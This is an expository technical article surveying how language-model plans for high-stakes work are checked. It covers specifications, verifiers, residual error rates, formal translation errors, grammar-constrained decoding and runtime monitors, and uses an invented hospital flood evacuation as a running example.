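# Checking and Voting on Language Model Plans in High-Stakes Work: Guarantees and Error Rates

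## What a guarantee about a plan can mean

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a given text with words likely to follow. People now use these models to draft plans. A *plan* is a sequence or schedule of actions meant to reach a goal under stated rules, and in medicine, transport or emergency work, a plan that breaks a rule can injure someone. Engineers therefore add constraint layers that restrict what the model can output or do, check the finished plan, and hold votes over repeated drafts. A "guarantee" about such a system can mean several things. In formal verification, it usually means a proof. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a lower bound on the probability that a property holds.

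### An invented example

The following case is invented and will serve throughout. A flood threatens a hospital with 40 inpatients, six of them on ventilators. Five ambulances must take them to three receiving hospitals. The coordinator asks a language model for a plan that lists every trip, with its vehicle, departure time, crew and destination. A program can check three of the rules:

- No receiving hospital gets more patients than it has free beds.
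- A nurse trained on ventilators travels with each ventilated patient.
- No ambulance crew works more than 12 hours.

The fourth requirement is that staff inform the families with appropriate care. That one needs judgement.

### How a language model drafts a plan

The model writes the plan one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process as a loop. Software splits the text so far into tokens, and the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary, where T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A decoder then picks one token, usually by a random draw from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the loop repeats.

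Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2. Each draw also affects everything after it, because the chosen token joins the text from which the model computes its next scores. If the first ambulance goes to the northern hospital in one draft and the southern in another, the bed counts differ for every later trip. This process has no built-in step that counts beds. A model can count them by writing out the sum, but it generates that sum token by token as well.

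Setting the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always takes the most probable token, often does not remove the variation in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He, describes 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero that produced 80 different completions. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This creates tiny numerical differences that can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. With routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Repeatability is useful to an auditor, but it does not make a plan correct, because a model that misreads the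 nurse roster will then misread it the same way every time. It also does not stop other people from updating the bed register while the model works.

### Why planning is unforgiving

Unlike a sum, the evacuation has a huge number of valid plans. Swapping two identical ambulances, for example, leaves a valid plan valid. A checker therefore has to test a draft against the rules instead of comparing it with an answer key. Parts of two valid plans also may not fit together. Suppose one plan fills the northern hospital's last ten beds in the morning and another fills them in the afternoon. Combining the first plan's morning with the second plan's afternoon would send 20 patients to ten beds. Having many valid plans also complicates voting over drafts, since correct drafts may disagree.

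Some actions also cannot be undone. In classical planning, the older branch of AI that works with explicit models of actions, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. *POLAR* (2026) traces how later work turned this yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. Agents are language models that call tools and act on the results. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the world, which software can only partly undo. It defines an action as irreversible if nothing compensates for it or if compensating would take too many resources. An ambulance sent to the wrong hospital can turn round, but the crew will still have lost hours. Harm to a ventilated patient who travelled without a trained nurse may be permanent.

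Even where an agent can return to a saved state, doing so often isn't enough to recover from a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 cases. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model did the annotation, and most of the runs were question-answering tasks, so the proportions may not carry over to hospitals. But an agent restored with a faulty plan would follow it again there too, which is a reason to find the fault before anyone carries out the plan.

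Longer plans are also less likely to be entirely right. An evacuation plan with 25 trips, each with a vehicle, a time, a crew and a destination, contains 100 decisions. If each decision is right with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, all t decisions are right with probability p^t. At 99% per decision, that gives 0.99^100, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the probability of success falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that is right 99% of the time per step drops below even odds at step 69, and one that is right 99.9% of the time does so at step 693. For the whole evacuation plan to be right 99% of the time, each decision must be right about 99.99% of the time. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore make much longer plans feasible, and *Solving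 a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) relies on this when it breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces.

The 37% is only a baseline, because its assumptions rarely hold. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in the main test fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. When the experimenters planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later, though models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. These were 2025 models, so the scores are dated, but newer evidence also counts against a fixed error rate per step. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which two reasoning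 models were asked for either a given number of steps or twice as many. In every experiment, accuracy on the shared first steps was lower in the longer version, and this seems to be largely because the longer task came with longer lists to search. Step accuracy measured on short exercises may well overestimate step accuracy in a long plan.

The share of plans without errors depends just as much on whether errors tend to occur in the same plans. If each of the 100 decisions is wrong in 1% of plans, the share of error-free plans can be anywhere from 0%, when every plan contains exactly one error, to 99%, when all the errors fall in the same 1% of plans. Anyone who wants the error rate of whole plans therefore has to measure it on whole plans.

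### Specifications, verifiers and their errors

A *specification* is the stated rules, written precisely enough for a program to decide whether a plan obeys them. Wang and colleagues give it four parts: a goal, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. In the evacuation, the goal is that all 40 patients reach a receiving hospital. The bed and nurse rules are conditions, the coordinator's own five ambulances limit the permitted actions, and crew hours are a budget, but nothing in the specification covers the families.

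A *verifier* is a program, language model or person that accepts or rejects a finished plan. It is *sound* if it never accepts a plan that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects a plan that meets the specification. Neither property is enough on its own, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Most verifiers sometimes accept a bad plan (a *false accept*) and sometimes reject a good one (a *false reject*). The false accept rate is the share of bad plans that are accepted, and the false reject rate is the share of good plans that are rejected. The people who depend on the system care most about the *residual error rate*, which is the share of wrong plans among those released after all checks.

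The residual error rate differs from the false accept rate because it also depends on how many of the drafts are bad. If 200 of 1,000 drafts are bad, a verifier with a false accept rate of 5% and a false reject rate of 10% releases 10 bad plans and 720 good ones, so the residual error rate is 10 in 730, or 1.4%. If the model gets worse and 800 of the 1,000 drafts are bad, the same verifier releases 40 bad plans and 180 good ones, and the residual error rate rises to 18%. With a sound verifier, the residual error rate measured against the specification is zero however poor the drafts are, and a worse model only adds time and rejected plans.

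### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

If the hospital tests its model on 1,000 past exercises and finds 98% of the plans correct, the result supports at best an *average-case* guarantee, meaning that about 98% of plans will be right over cases drawn in the same way. It does not identify which plans will be right, and a night with a bridge closed and a third of the nurses absent may resemble none of the exercises. A *worst-case* guarantee holds for every input, including those nobody thought to test.

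Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, show how the two kinds can work together. (The NeurIPS 2025 version is titled *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.) They train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, a simple program that a person wrote for the task. The verifier has soundness error s if, for every input and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most s. This must hold against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power that knows how the verifier works. The model is "β-Self-Proving" if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β. Together, the verifier's worst-case bound s and the model's average-case bound β imply that the model is correct with probability at least β − s on that distribution.

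The experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18 the answer is 6, and a proof is the pair of multipliers −1 and 1, because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. A checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum equals 6. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6. No false answer has such a proof, so the soundness error is zero.

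A small model trained only to answer was right 99.8% of the time but proved none of its answers. A model trained on accepted proofs proved 60.3% of its answers. When the training examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation, the model gave the right answer for 98.6% of inputs and proved it for 96.0%. The verifier rejected the other 4%, of which 1.4% were wrong and 2.6% were right but lacked a valid proof. For someone relying on a single answer, this last model is much better despite its lower average accuracy, because an answer the verifier accepts is certainly right.

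Amit and colleagues extend the definitions to problems with many correct outputs, as planning requires. The three checkable evacuation rules do not need a separate proof, because a program can count beds, nurses and hours directly from the plan and the hospital's records. But each verifier fits a particular task, and somebody has to show by analysis that it is sound.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

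If the coordinator hears that the evacuation plan has "passed", the strongest claim a program can support is that *this plan obeys the written rules*. That claim requires a sound verifier to have accepted this particular plan, and reasons to trust the verifier's code and the data it reads. The model's track record doesn't matter. The data are less reliable than the code because some facts come to light only later. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot whose plan to visit three rooms satisfies its instructions and the house rules, but current information then shows that one room is closed for a clinical procedure. Likewise, the evacuation plan can pass at noon and be wrong by two o'clock if another ward has taken the beds.

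The claim that at most 1% of released plans are wrong describes a population of plans. Testing it requires a sample of released plans from the kind of cases the system will meet, a definition of "wrong", and a way to identify wrong plans that is more trustworthy than the check under test. If "wrong" means breaking the written rules, a sound verifier that every plan must pass guarantees that each released plan follows them, so the error rate is zero. A 1% error rate across released plans, however, does not show that a particular plan is correct.

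Repeated sampling can support a third claim, that *the model's most frequent answer has been identified*. This takes enough independent drafts, with one answer far enough ahead of the next that chance is an unlikely explanation. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a few hundred draws at a temperature of 1 would leave almost no doubt that looking up the order is the most frequent choice, but they would not show whether it is the right one. If 90 of 100 evacuation drafts put the same nurse in two ambulances at once, 1,000 more drafts will only make it more certain that the model tends to make this mistake.

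The claim that *the plan is good for the people it affects* is of a different sort. A verifier's acceptance supports it only as far as the specification captures what matters to those people. It also needs the judgement of people who know the patients and families, and a later check on what happened to them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, lists translating requirements into formal language as an open problem. Part of the fourth evacuation requirement can be translated, since a program can check whether the schedule has staff telephone a named relative before each patient leaves. A nurse on the ward would have to judge whether the caller has ten minutes or one, and whether the caller knows that this patient's husband is also in hospital.

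## Writing the rules so that a program can check them

The hospital's rules start out as English policy documents and the unwritten knowledge of the people who run the wards. Turning them into a specification takes five steps: collect the rules, sort them by strictness, choose a formal language, translate, and test the translation. A mistake in any step can cause even a flawless checker to approve a dangerous plan. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because nobody wrote down that the output must contain the same items as the input.

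### Collecting and sorting the rules

Exceptions often sit far from the rules they modify. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Amazon Web Services, first appeared November 2025), An, Bayless and colleagues used language models to translate an airline's refund policy. An early passage denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a much later one grants refunds to passengers whom the airline refused to board. The software turned both passages into rules without exceptions, which together implied that no passenger could be refused boarding on a flight that operated. Similarly, a hospital's 12-hour limit for crews could have an emergency exception in an appendix.

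Collecting the rules also reveals ambiguities, such as whether the 12 hours include the shift a crew worked before the flood. Somebody with authority over the rota has to decide this before anyone translates the rule, or the translator will decide it by accident.

The next step is to separate *hard constraints*, which a plan must satisfy, from *soft constraints*, which are preferences. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool built around this split. Users type each rule in English and mark it hard or soft. A model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach, tests the hard rules. A language model rates the plan against the soft rules, giving one to five stars and an explanation. An earlier version of the tool had a slider for strictness, but users found its numbers hard to set and interpret.

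The bed, nurse and crew rules are hard. "Send relatives to the same hospital where possible" is soft, and treating it as hard could leave the coordinator with no valid plan. The duty to inform families with appropriate care fits neither label well. It is mandatory but needs judgement, so a named person has to approve that part. U-Define shows users all its candidate plans, ranked by the number of hard rules they break. That may suit a family holiday, one of the test scenarios, but the hospital should not release a plan that breaks any hard rule.

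### Choosing a language and a vocabulary

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes which actions are possible. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a domain file defines the types of object and the preconditions and effects of each action, while a problem file lists the objects, starting facts and goal of one task. For the evacuation, the action "drive a ventilated patient" would have a trained nurse aboard as a precondition. If the domain file also contains an ordinary "drive a patient" action, that action's preconditions must exclude ventilated patients, or a plan could use it to move them without a nurse.

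Linear temporal logic (LTL) suits rules about order and time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment", and U means "until". The nurse rule for ventilated patient 3 becomes

`G (travelling_3 -> nurse_3)`

where the arrow means "if … then", `travelling_3` is true while patient 3 is in a moving ambulance, and `nurse_3` is true while a ventilator-trained nurse is in the same ambulance. The specification needs one such formula for each of the six ventilated patients.

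Rules about beds and hours involve arithmetic, so they suit an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints together. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the operator comes first, so the bed rule for the northern hospital is `(<= patients_north beds_north)`. A solver can also test the rules before anyone drafts a plan. If the three receiving hospitals have 35 free beds between them, it will report that no plan for 40 patients exists.

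Whatever language the rules are written in, the facts should be named before the formulas are written. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) lists duplicate names among the typical errors of generated models, such as `tile-clear` and `tile-free` for the same fact. If the roster software updates `nurse_3` but a rule calls the same fact `escort_3`, roster updates don't affect the rule. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, suggest supplying the vocabulary in advance, with each name representing a single fact in positive form.

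### How a translation goes wrong

Suppose the translator drops the G from the nurse rule and writes `travelling_3 -> nurse_3`. In LTL, a formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first moment. Here is a plan that leaves patient 3 without a nurse:

| Time | Patient 3 | Trained nurse with patient 3 | Value of `travelling_3 -> nurse_3` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | On the ward | No | True |
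| 14:00 | In ambulance 2 | No | False |
| 14:50 | At the northern hospital | No | True |

At noon the patient is not travelling, and an "if … then" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the checker accepts the plan. Patient 3 then spends 50 minutes on a ventilator with nobody trained to manage it. With the G, the checker tests every moment and rejects the plan at 14:00.

The faulty rule accepts every plan that starts with patient 3 on the ward, so in practice it is always true. Engineers call a pass under such a rule *vacuous*. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes an older report on hardware verification at IBM. In that report, about 20% of formulas were typically trivially valid in the first runs, and this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

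Newcomb and Ochoa checked 450 machine-written LTL formulas by hand and recorded why the bad ones failed. The most common fault was missing logic, such as an omitted phrase (32 cases), followed by badly formulated propositions (29), formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated (23), and missing temporal operators (18). Some formulas had several faults.

One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Across models, many formulas meant "if neither condition holds, an override is permitted". This doesn't forbid an override when one of the conditions holds, an error that is easy to miss. In the evacuation, a model could translate "ambulances may use the river road except while it is flooded" as "if the road is not flooded, ambulances may use it", and a plan that sends an ambulance down the flooded road would then pass the check.

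Clauses also go missing because they are too obvious to write down. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a rule that the cook must get a snack during cooking became a rule that the cook must get one at some time. The nurse rule has a similar gap even with the G. If a plan lists the same nurse in ambulances 2 and 4 at 14:00, the formulas for both patients are true. The specification also needs a rule that nobody can be in two vehicles at once.

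Errors can also come from the facts that the formulas use. `nurse_3` is true because the roster marks a nurse as trained on ventilators. If that nurse's certificate expired last month and nobody updated the roster, the program will still accept the plan, even if the rules were translated perfectly. Each fact in the vocabulary therefore needs a source and somebody responsible for keeping it current.

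### How often translations are wrong

Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one into temporal logic five times. First attempts were correct 63% of the time for GPT 5-mini and 83% for GPT 5.2, with the other models in between. For 87% to 93% of the requirements, depending on the model, at least one of the five attempts was correct, but someone who can read temporal logic still has to pick it out. A requirement's difficulty was also hard to predict from its wording. All the models translated one long requirement about repeated connection attempts correctly every time, but only 17% of attempts at the short one about overrides were correct.

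*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) reports much higher error rates for GPT-5.2, between 50% and 65% on three tiers of LTL translations. An error rate measured on one set of rules is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, so a hospital has to measure the error rate on its own rules.

Newer models do better, at least on simple tasks. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had models write PDDL problem files from English descriptions, with up to three attempts each. On one benchmark of small puzzles, the share of files with the same meaning as the reference was 27% for GPT-4.1-mini, 93% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Opus 4.7. But four of the 59 files GPT-5.5 completed described a different task, even though all 59 passed every check that would be available in real use, including a planner, a plan validator and a language model acting as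 critic.

For problems with time and quantities, which are closer to an evacuation, 98% of GPT-5.5's files passed the checks but only 7% matched the reference. Most of the files that passed without matching may still be correct, because two different files can describe the same task. The true error rate is unknown, since the match rate is too strict a measure and the acceptance rate too lenient. The critic's verdicts are also too unreliable to establish it. In a manual audit of 24 outputs from the GPT-4.1-mini runs, the critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

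### What translation errors do to a check

A formal check built on an untested translation can be less accurate than asking the model directly. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, and compared two ways of deciding whether each plan was valid. In one, the language model judged the plan itself. In the other, it translated the plan and its goal into a formal model and an LTL formula, and a model checker gave the verdict. Except for the percentage of unusable translations, the percentages below exclude cases in which the translation could not run.

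| Method | Unusable translations | Accuracy | Valid plans rejected | Invalid plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, formal check | 6.9% | 95.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, formal check | 34.6% | 52.1% | 54.5% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% | 32.0% | 3.0% |

If unusable translations count as failures, the accuracy of the formal check falls to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o. The weak point was the translation, not the model checker, because each plan was translated afresh and nobody reviewed the result. A hospital can translate its rules once, test them, and require plans in a fixed table format that needs no translation. The direct judgements were good, but they support only a claim about average accuracy on problems like these.

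An and colleagues built a system, Automated Reasoning checks, that first translates a policy document into SMT-LIB rules, and does so only once. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver then compares the translations. In the strictest setting, the system approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the conclusion follows from the rules. They tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs, running each three times, with rules that no person had reviewed.

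Of the 1,689 decisions, 10 were wrong approvals. An and colleagues report this as 99.4% "soundness", meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. This is much weaker than the soundness of a verifier, which allows no wrong approvals. Only 179 of the decisions were approvals, so the residual error rate was 10 of 179, or 5.6%.

The system had a very high false reject rate, approving only 169 of 1,131 valid answers (14.9%). With a single translation instead of three, it approved 317 valid answers and 27 invalid ones, so requiring the three translations to agree removed 63% of the wrong approvals and 47% of the right ones. Three language models that judged the answers directly and had to agree approved 366 valid answers and 30 invalid ones, a residual error rate of 7.6%. An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a rejected answer only goes back for revision or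 to a person, while a wrong approval can do harm at scale. That is reasonable for a refund desk, but a flood coordinator with one reviewer and water rising may not be able to use a check that rejects 85% of good plans.

### Testing the translation

The easiest way to test a checker is to take a plan that everyone agrees is valid, break one rule in it, and see whether the checker rejects it. Removing the nurse from patient 3's trip would have exposed the missing G at once. Cases on the boundary matter most. The checker must accept ten patients for ten beds but reject 11, and accept a crew shift of exactly 12 hours but reject one of 12 hours and one minute. *SpecRL* (2026) scores a specification by the share of deliberately wrong outputs it rejects. In *MutDafny*, Amaral (2025) planted faults in programs to see whether their specifications would catch them, and found five weak specifications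 by examining some of the undetected faults by hand. This method only covers violations that somebody thought to plant, so if nobody imagines the same nurse in two ambulances, no test will include it.

Clause-by-clause coverage can find a different kind of gap. One model translates the formula back into English, and a second looks for clauses in either the translation or the original rule that have no counterpart in the other. The faulty nurse rule would come back as "if patient 3 is travelling at the start of the plan, a trained nurse is present", and the words "at the start" have no counterpart in the original. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combined this comparison with program tests and questions to a simulated user who knew the right answer. On one set of Java rules, a small model's share of correct translations rose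 from 75% to 91.6%.

Amster and colleagues add that the model doing the back-translation should never see the original rule, because it may otherwise repeat what the rule was meant to express. They tested this blind comparison on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. The benchmark included 182 defective pairs in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and the Dafny verifier passed all of them. The blind comparison missed 5.5% of these and wrongly disputed 8.3% of the correct pairs. It missed 11.6% of the defective statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. With the strongest judge they tried, the method had almost no advantage over a well-briefed single model.

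Another test compares two translations of the same rule. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a model translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. Before any repair, the versions matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. The rules that repair did not fix tended to involve exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depend on something else, or concepts missing from the vocabulary. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence of a correct translation than disagreement is of an error. If the first translation drops a clause, the English version made from it lacks the clause too, and the second translation will match. This is a *common-cause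 error*, one that several samples, models or checks make or miss together for the same reason. Two people or models that each start from the original rule avoid copying an omission in this way, but they can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

When two translations differ, a solver can often produce a concrete case that one accepts and the other rejects. Liu and colleagues ask the user to judge such cases. A ward nurse who has never seen a temporal operator can recognize that the plan for patient 3 is unacceptable, and that judgment settles the question about the G operator.

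That makes expert review more practical, but experts still need to read every rule. For the airline policy, An and colleagues gave reviewers both the SMT-LIB rules and a plain English version, which they generated from fixed templates so that no language model could introduce new errors. Review took several person-hours. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the system approved 20 of the 44 valid answers instead of 11. The test was small and only about a third of the questions had been kept out of the review, but the results suggest that review can reduce both kinds of error. Amrollahi and colleagues advise having a qualified expert in formal methods review even translations that pass their test before using them in safety-critical work. The hospital would also need a clinician to review them, since neither reviewer could spot all the faults alone.

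Even after all these tests, a formal guarantee still depends on the specification and the data. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested an agent in a file system where its actions had to satisfy rules checked by Lean. The check blocked 67% of the unsafe actions planted in the test, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The remaining third got through because the rules had no clauses covering them, although the proofs about the written rules were correct. An approved evacuation plan should therefore be labelled with the version of the rules and the time of the bed register that the checker used.

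## Restricting what the model can output or do

Engineers can enforce some tested rules while the model is writing and others when an agent tries to act. Some constraint layers make a forbidden output or action impossible, as long as their code and data are correct. Others, such as written instructions, only make it less likely.

### Masking forbidden tokens

*Grammar-constrained decoding* applies a grammar while the model generates text. A grammar is a set of rules for well-formed text, such as which fields a form has and which values each field may take. Before drawing each token, software finds the tokens that could still lead to well-formed text, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one.

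Suppose the hospital wants every trip written in the form `ambulance 2 to north at 14:00`. Its grammar allows ambulance numbers from 1 to 5, the hospitals north, south and east, and any time of day. The model has written `ambulance 2 to`. If each word is one token, the next step might look like this:

| Next word | Probability before the mask | Permitted | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
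| north | 0.50 | Yes | 0.625 |
| south | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 |
| east | 0.10 | Yes | 0.125 |
| whichever | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| the | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The permitted words had a total probability of 0.80, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.80. This guarantees that the next word is the name of a receiving hospital. But the grammar has no information about free beds, so the mask raises the probability of sending the ambulance to the northern hospital from 0.50 to 0.625 even if that hospital is full.

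The method guarantees the plan's format, provided that generation finishes. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through trip 19, the hospital has only the beginning of a plan. Even a finished plan can name a hospital with no beds or leave out four patients. Engineers could rebuild the grammar before each trip so that it lists only hospitals with free beds, but then another program has to count the beds, and the guarantee depends on that count being right. The grammar also needs an entry for "no destination available", because without one the model has to name a hospital even when all three are full.

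Several earlier studies found that constrained decoding made models reason worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most of that loss to comparisons between different prompts and output formats. They also prove that a mask does no harm under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the correct answer must fit the grammar. Its probability under the mask is then

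`P(answer) / (Z1 × Z2 × … × ZT)`

where each Z is the share of probability that the permitted tokens held at that step, 0.80 in the example. No share exceeds 1, so the correct answer cannot become less likely. If the grammar excludes the correct answer, however, its probability drops to zero.

The same formula applies to wrong answers that fit the grammar. The boost is largest for answers that pass through steps where the mask removed the most probability, so masking can change which well-formed answer is most probable. Training a model to write within the grammar helps. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the method in *GrammarRL* (2026) added an average of 9.8 points to the scores of constrained decoding that always takes the most probable permitted token.

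Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned in ordinary text, and a second language model then extracted the answer. A mask that permitted only four-letter answers raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for the smallest model and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. When Qwen3.5-9B had to reason inside JSON, a format of named fields, its accuracy averaged 77% even with the mask, though this varied widely between prompts. A hospital would therefore do better to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final plan.

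For small models, the gain from a mask depends heavily on the question. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that a mask raised the quality score by 0.90 on a question that required a JSON object with specified fields, by 0.35 on one with 24 permitted categories, and by only 0.04 to 0.05 on questions with five categories. The mask had little effect on speed, slowing one model by 0.064 seconds and making a larger one 0.20 seconds faster. With the preprocessing described in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), constrained decoding runs at close to normal speed.

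### Checking each action before it takes effect

A *runtime monitor* is a program between an agent and its tools, the functions through which the agent books beds or dispatches vehicles. It checks each proposed action and blocks any that would break a rule. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor called Agent-C, which keeps a history of every tool call with its inputs and results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C goes through these steps:

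1. It reads the call and looks up the current facts that the rules mention.
2. It adds the call to a copy of the history.
3. It uses an SMT solver to determine whether the extended history could still end without breaking a rule.
4. If so, it releases the call. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model try again, up to a limit.

One rule for a shop's customer-service agent lets it open an order only if an earlier call found the customer's account and the order belongs to that account. A similar rule for the evacuation would let ambulance 2 leave with patient 3 only if the history shows that a ventilator-trained nurse boarded and has not got off since. If the nurse boarded at 13:50 and went back to the ward at 13:55, the monitor would block the 14:00 departure.

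Kamath and colleagues prove that a history that obeys the rules will still obey them after any call that Agent-C releases. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. A hospital's bed register does not meet that assumption, because other wards keep updating it. Checking again when a booking takes effect would reduce the risk of acting on old data, and Wang and colleagues describe a service that rejects proposals that are out of date by then.

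Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. GPT-5 followed the policy in 91.9% of the retail tasks and 71.3% of the airline tasks when the policy was only in its prompt. With Agent-C, both figures were 100%. The share of tasks completed without breaking the policy also rose, from 71.0% to 73.6% for retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% for airline. More than half of the airline tasks still failed, although the agent broke no rules. The researchers translated the benchmark's written policies into Agent-C's language, so the 100% depends on their translation. In one retail test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 do the translation and got the same results.

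Blocking forbidden actions can help an agent finish its task as well as keep it within the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few small checks in ordinary code raised task success, because some forbidden changes to a database make the task impossible to complete. The benefit depends on how many bad actions the checks can catch. In *SAGE* (2026), a check on household robot plans raised the share of successful steps by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards. For planners that already had more structure, the gains were smaller and not statistically significant.

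### Forbidden acts and required acts

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a program that can only follow an execution and halt it can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules for which any violation is certain after a finite number of steps and can't be repaired by anything that happens later. "No ventilated patient travels without a trained nurse" is a safety property. "Every patient eventually reaches a receiving hospital" is not, because an ambulance might still come however long a patient has waited, so there is never a definite violation for the program to prevent.

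A monitor that refuses single actions and lets the agent carry on has a similar limit. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a booking agent whose gate can block a wrong booking but can't make the agent place the right one, so the remaining failures are omissions. In the evacuation, a monitor could correctly block every bad trip proposed for patient 17, and the patient could still be on the ward when the water arrives.

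A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce a deadline. "Patient 17 leaves by 16:00" is a safety property, since anyone can tell at 16:00 whether the patient has left, but the monitor would have to stop time to prevent a violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends Schneider's theory to such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

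Agent-C's rule language can express required acts, such as closing a file after opening it. The monitor lets the model open the file because the model could still close it later. If the model then tries to end the session with the file open, Agent-C ends the session in an error state, and the file stays open.

One way around this is to make the required act a condition for something else. *VIGIL* (2026) includes rules that require an agent to meet an obligation before it releases a result. Similarly, the hospital could rule that no ambulance leaves until staff have phoned the patient's relative. The monitor can enforce that rule, but an ambulance that never leaves also satisfies it.

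*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) builds a "shield" for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands through a language model. If a command would break a rule, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. Software computes the shield in advance by treating the rules as a game against the worst terrain and disturbances that the researchers' model of the environment allows. Because the shield can issue commands, its rules can also require actions, such as eventually slowing to a walk after a disturbance.

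In 480 simulated runs with commands from a human operator, the robot broke the rules 495 times without the shield and never with it. In a separate test with odd or vague commands, the robot was about a third slower on average with the shield. The method works because walking is one of the robot's own commands, but a shield for the evacuation could not supply a missing nurse.

### When blocking strands a plan

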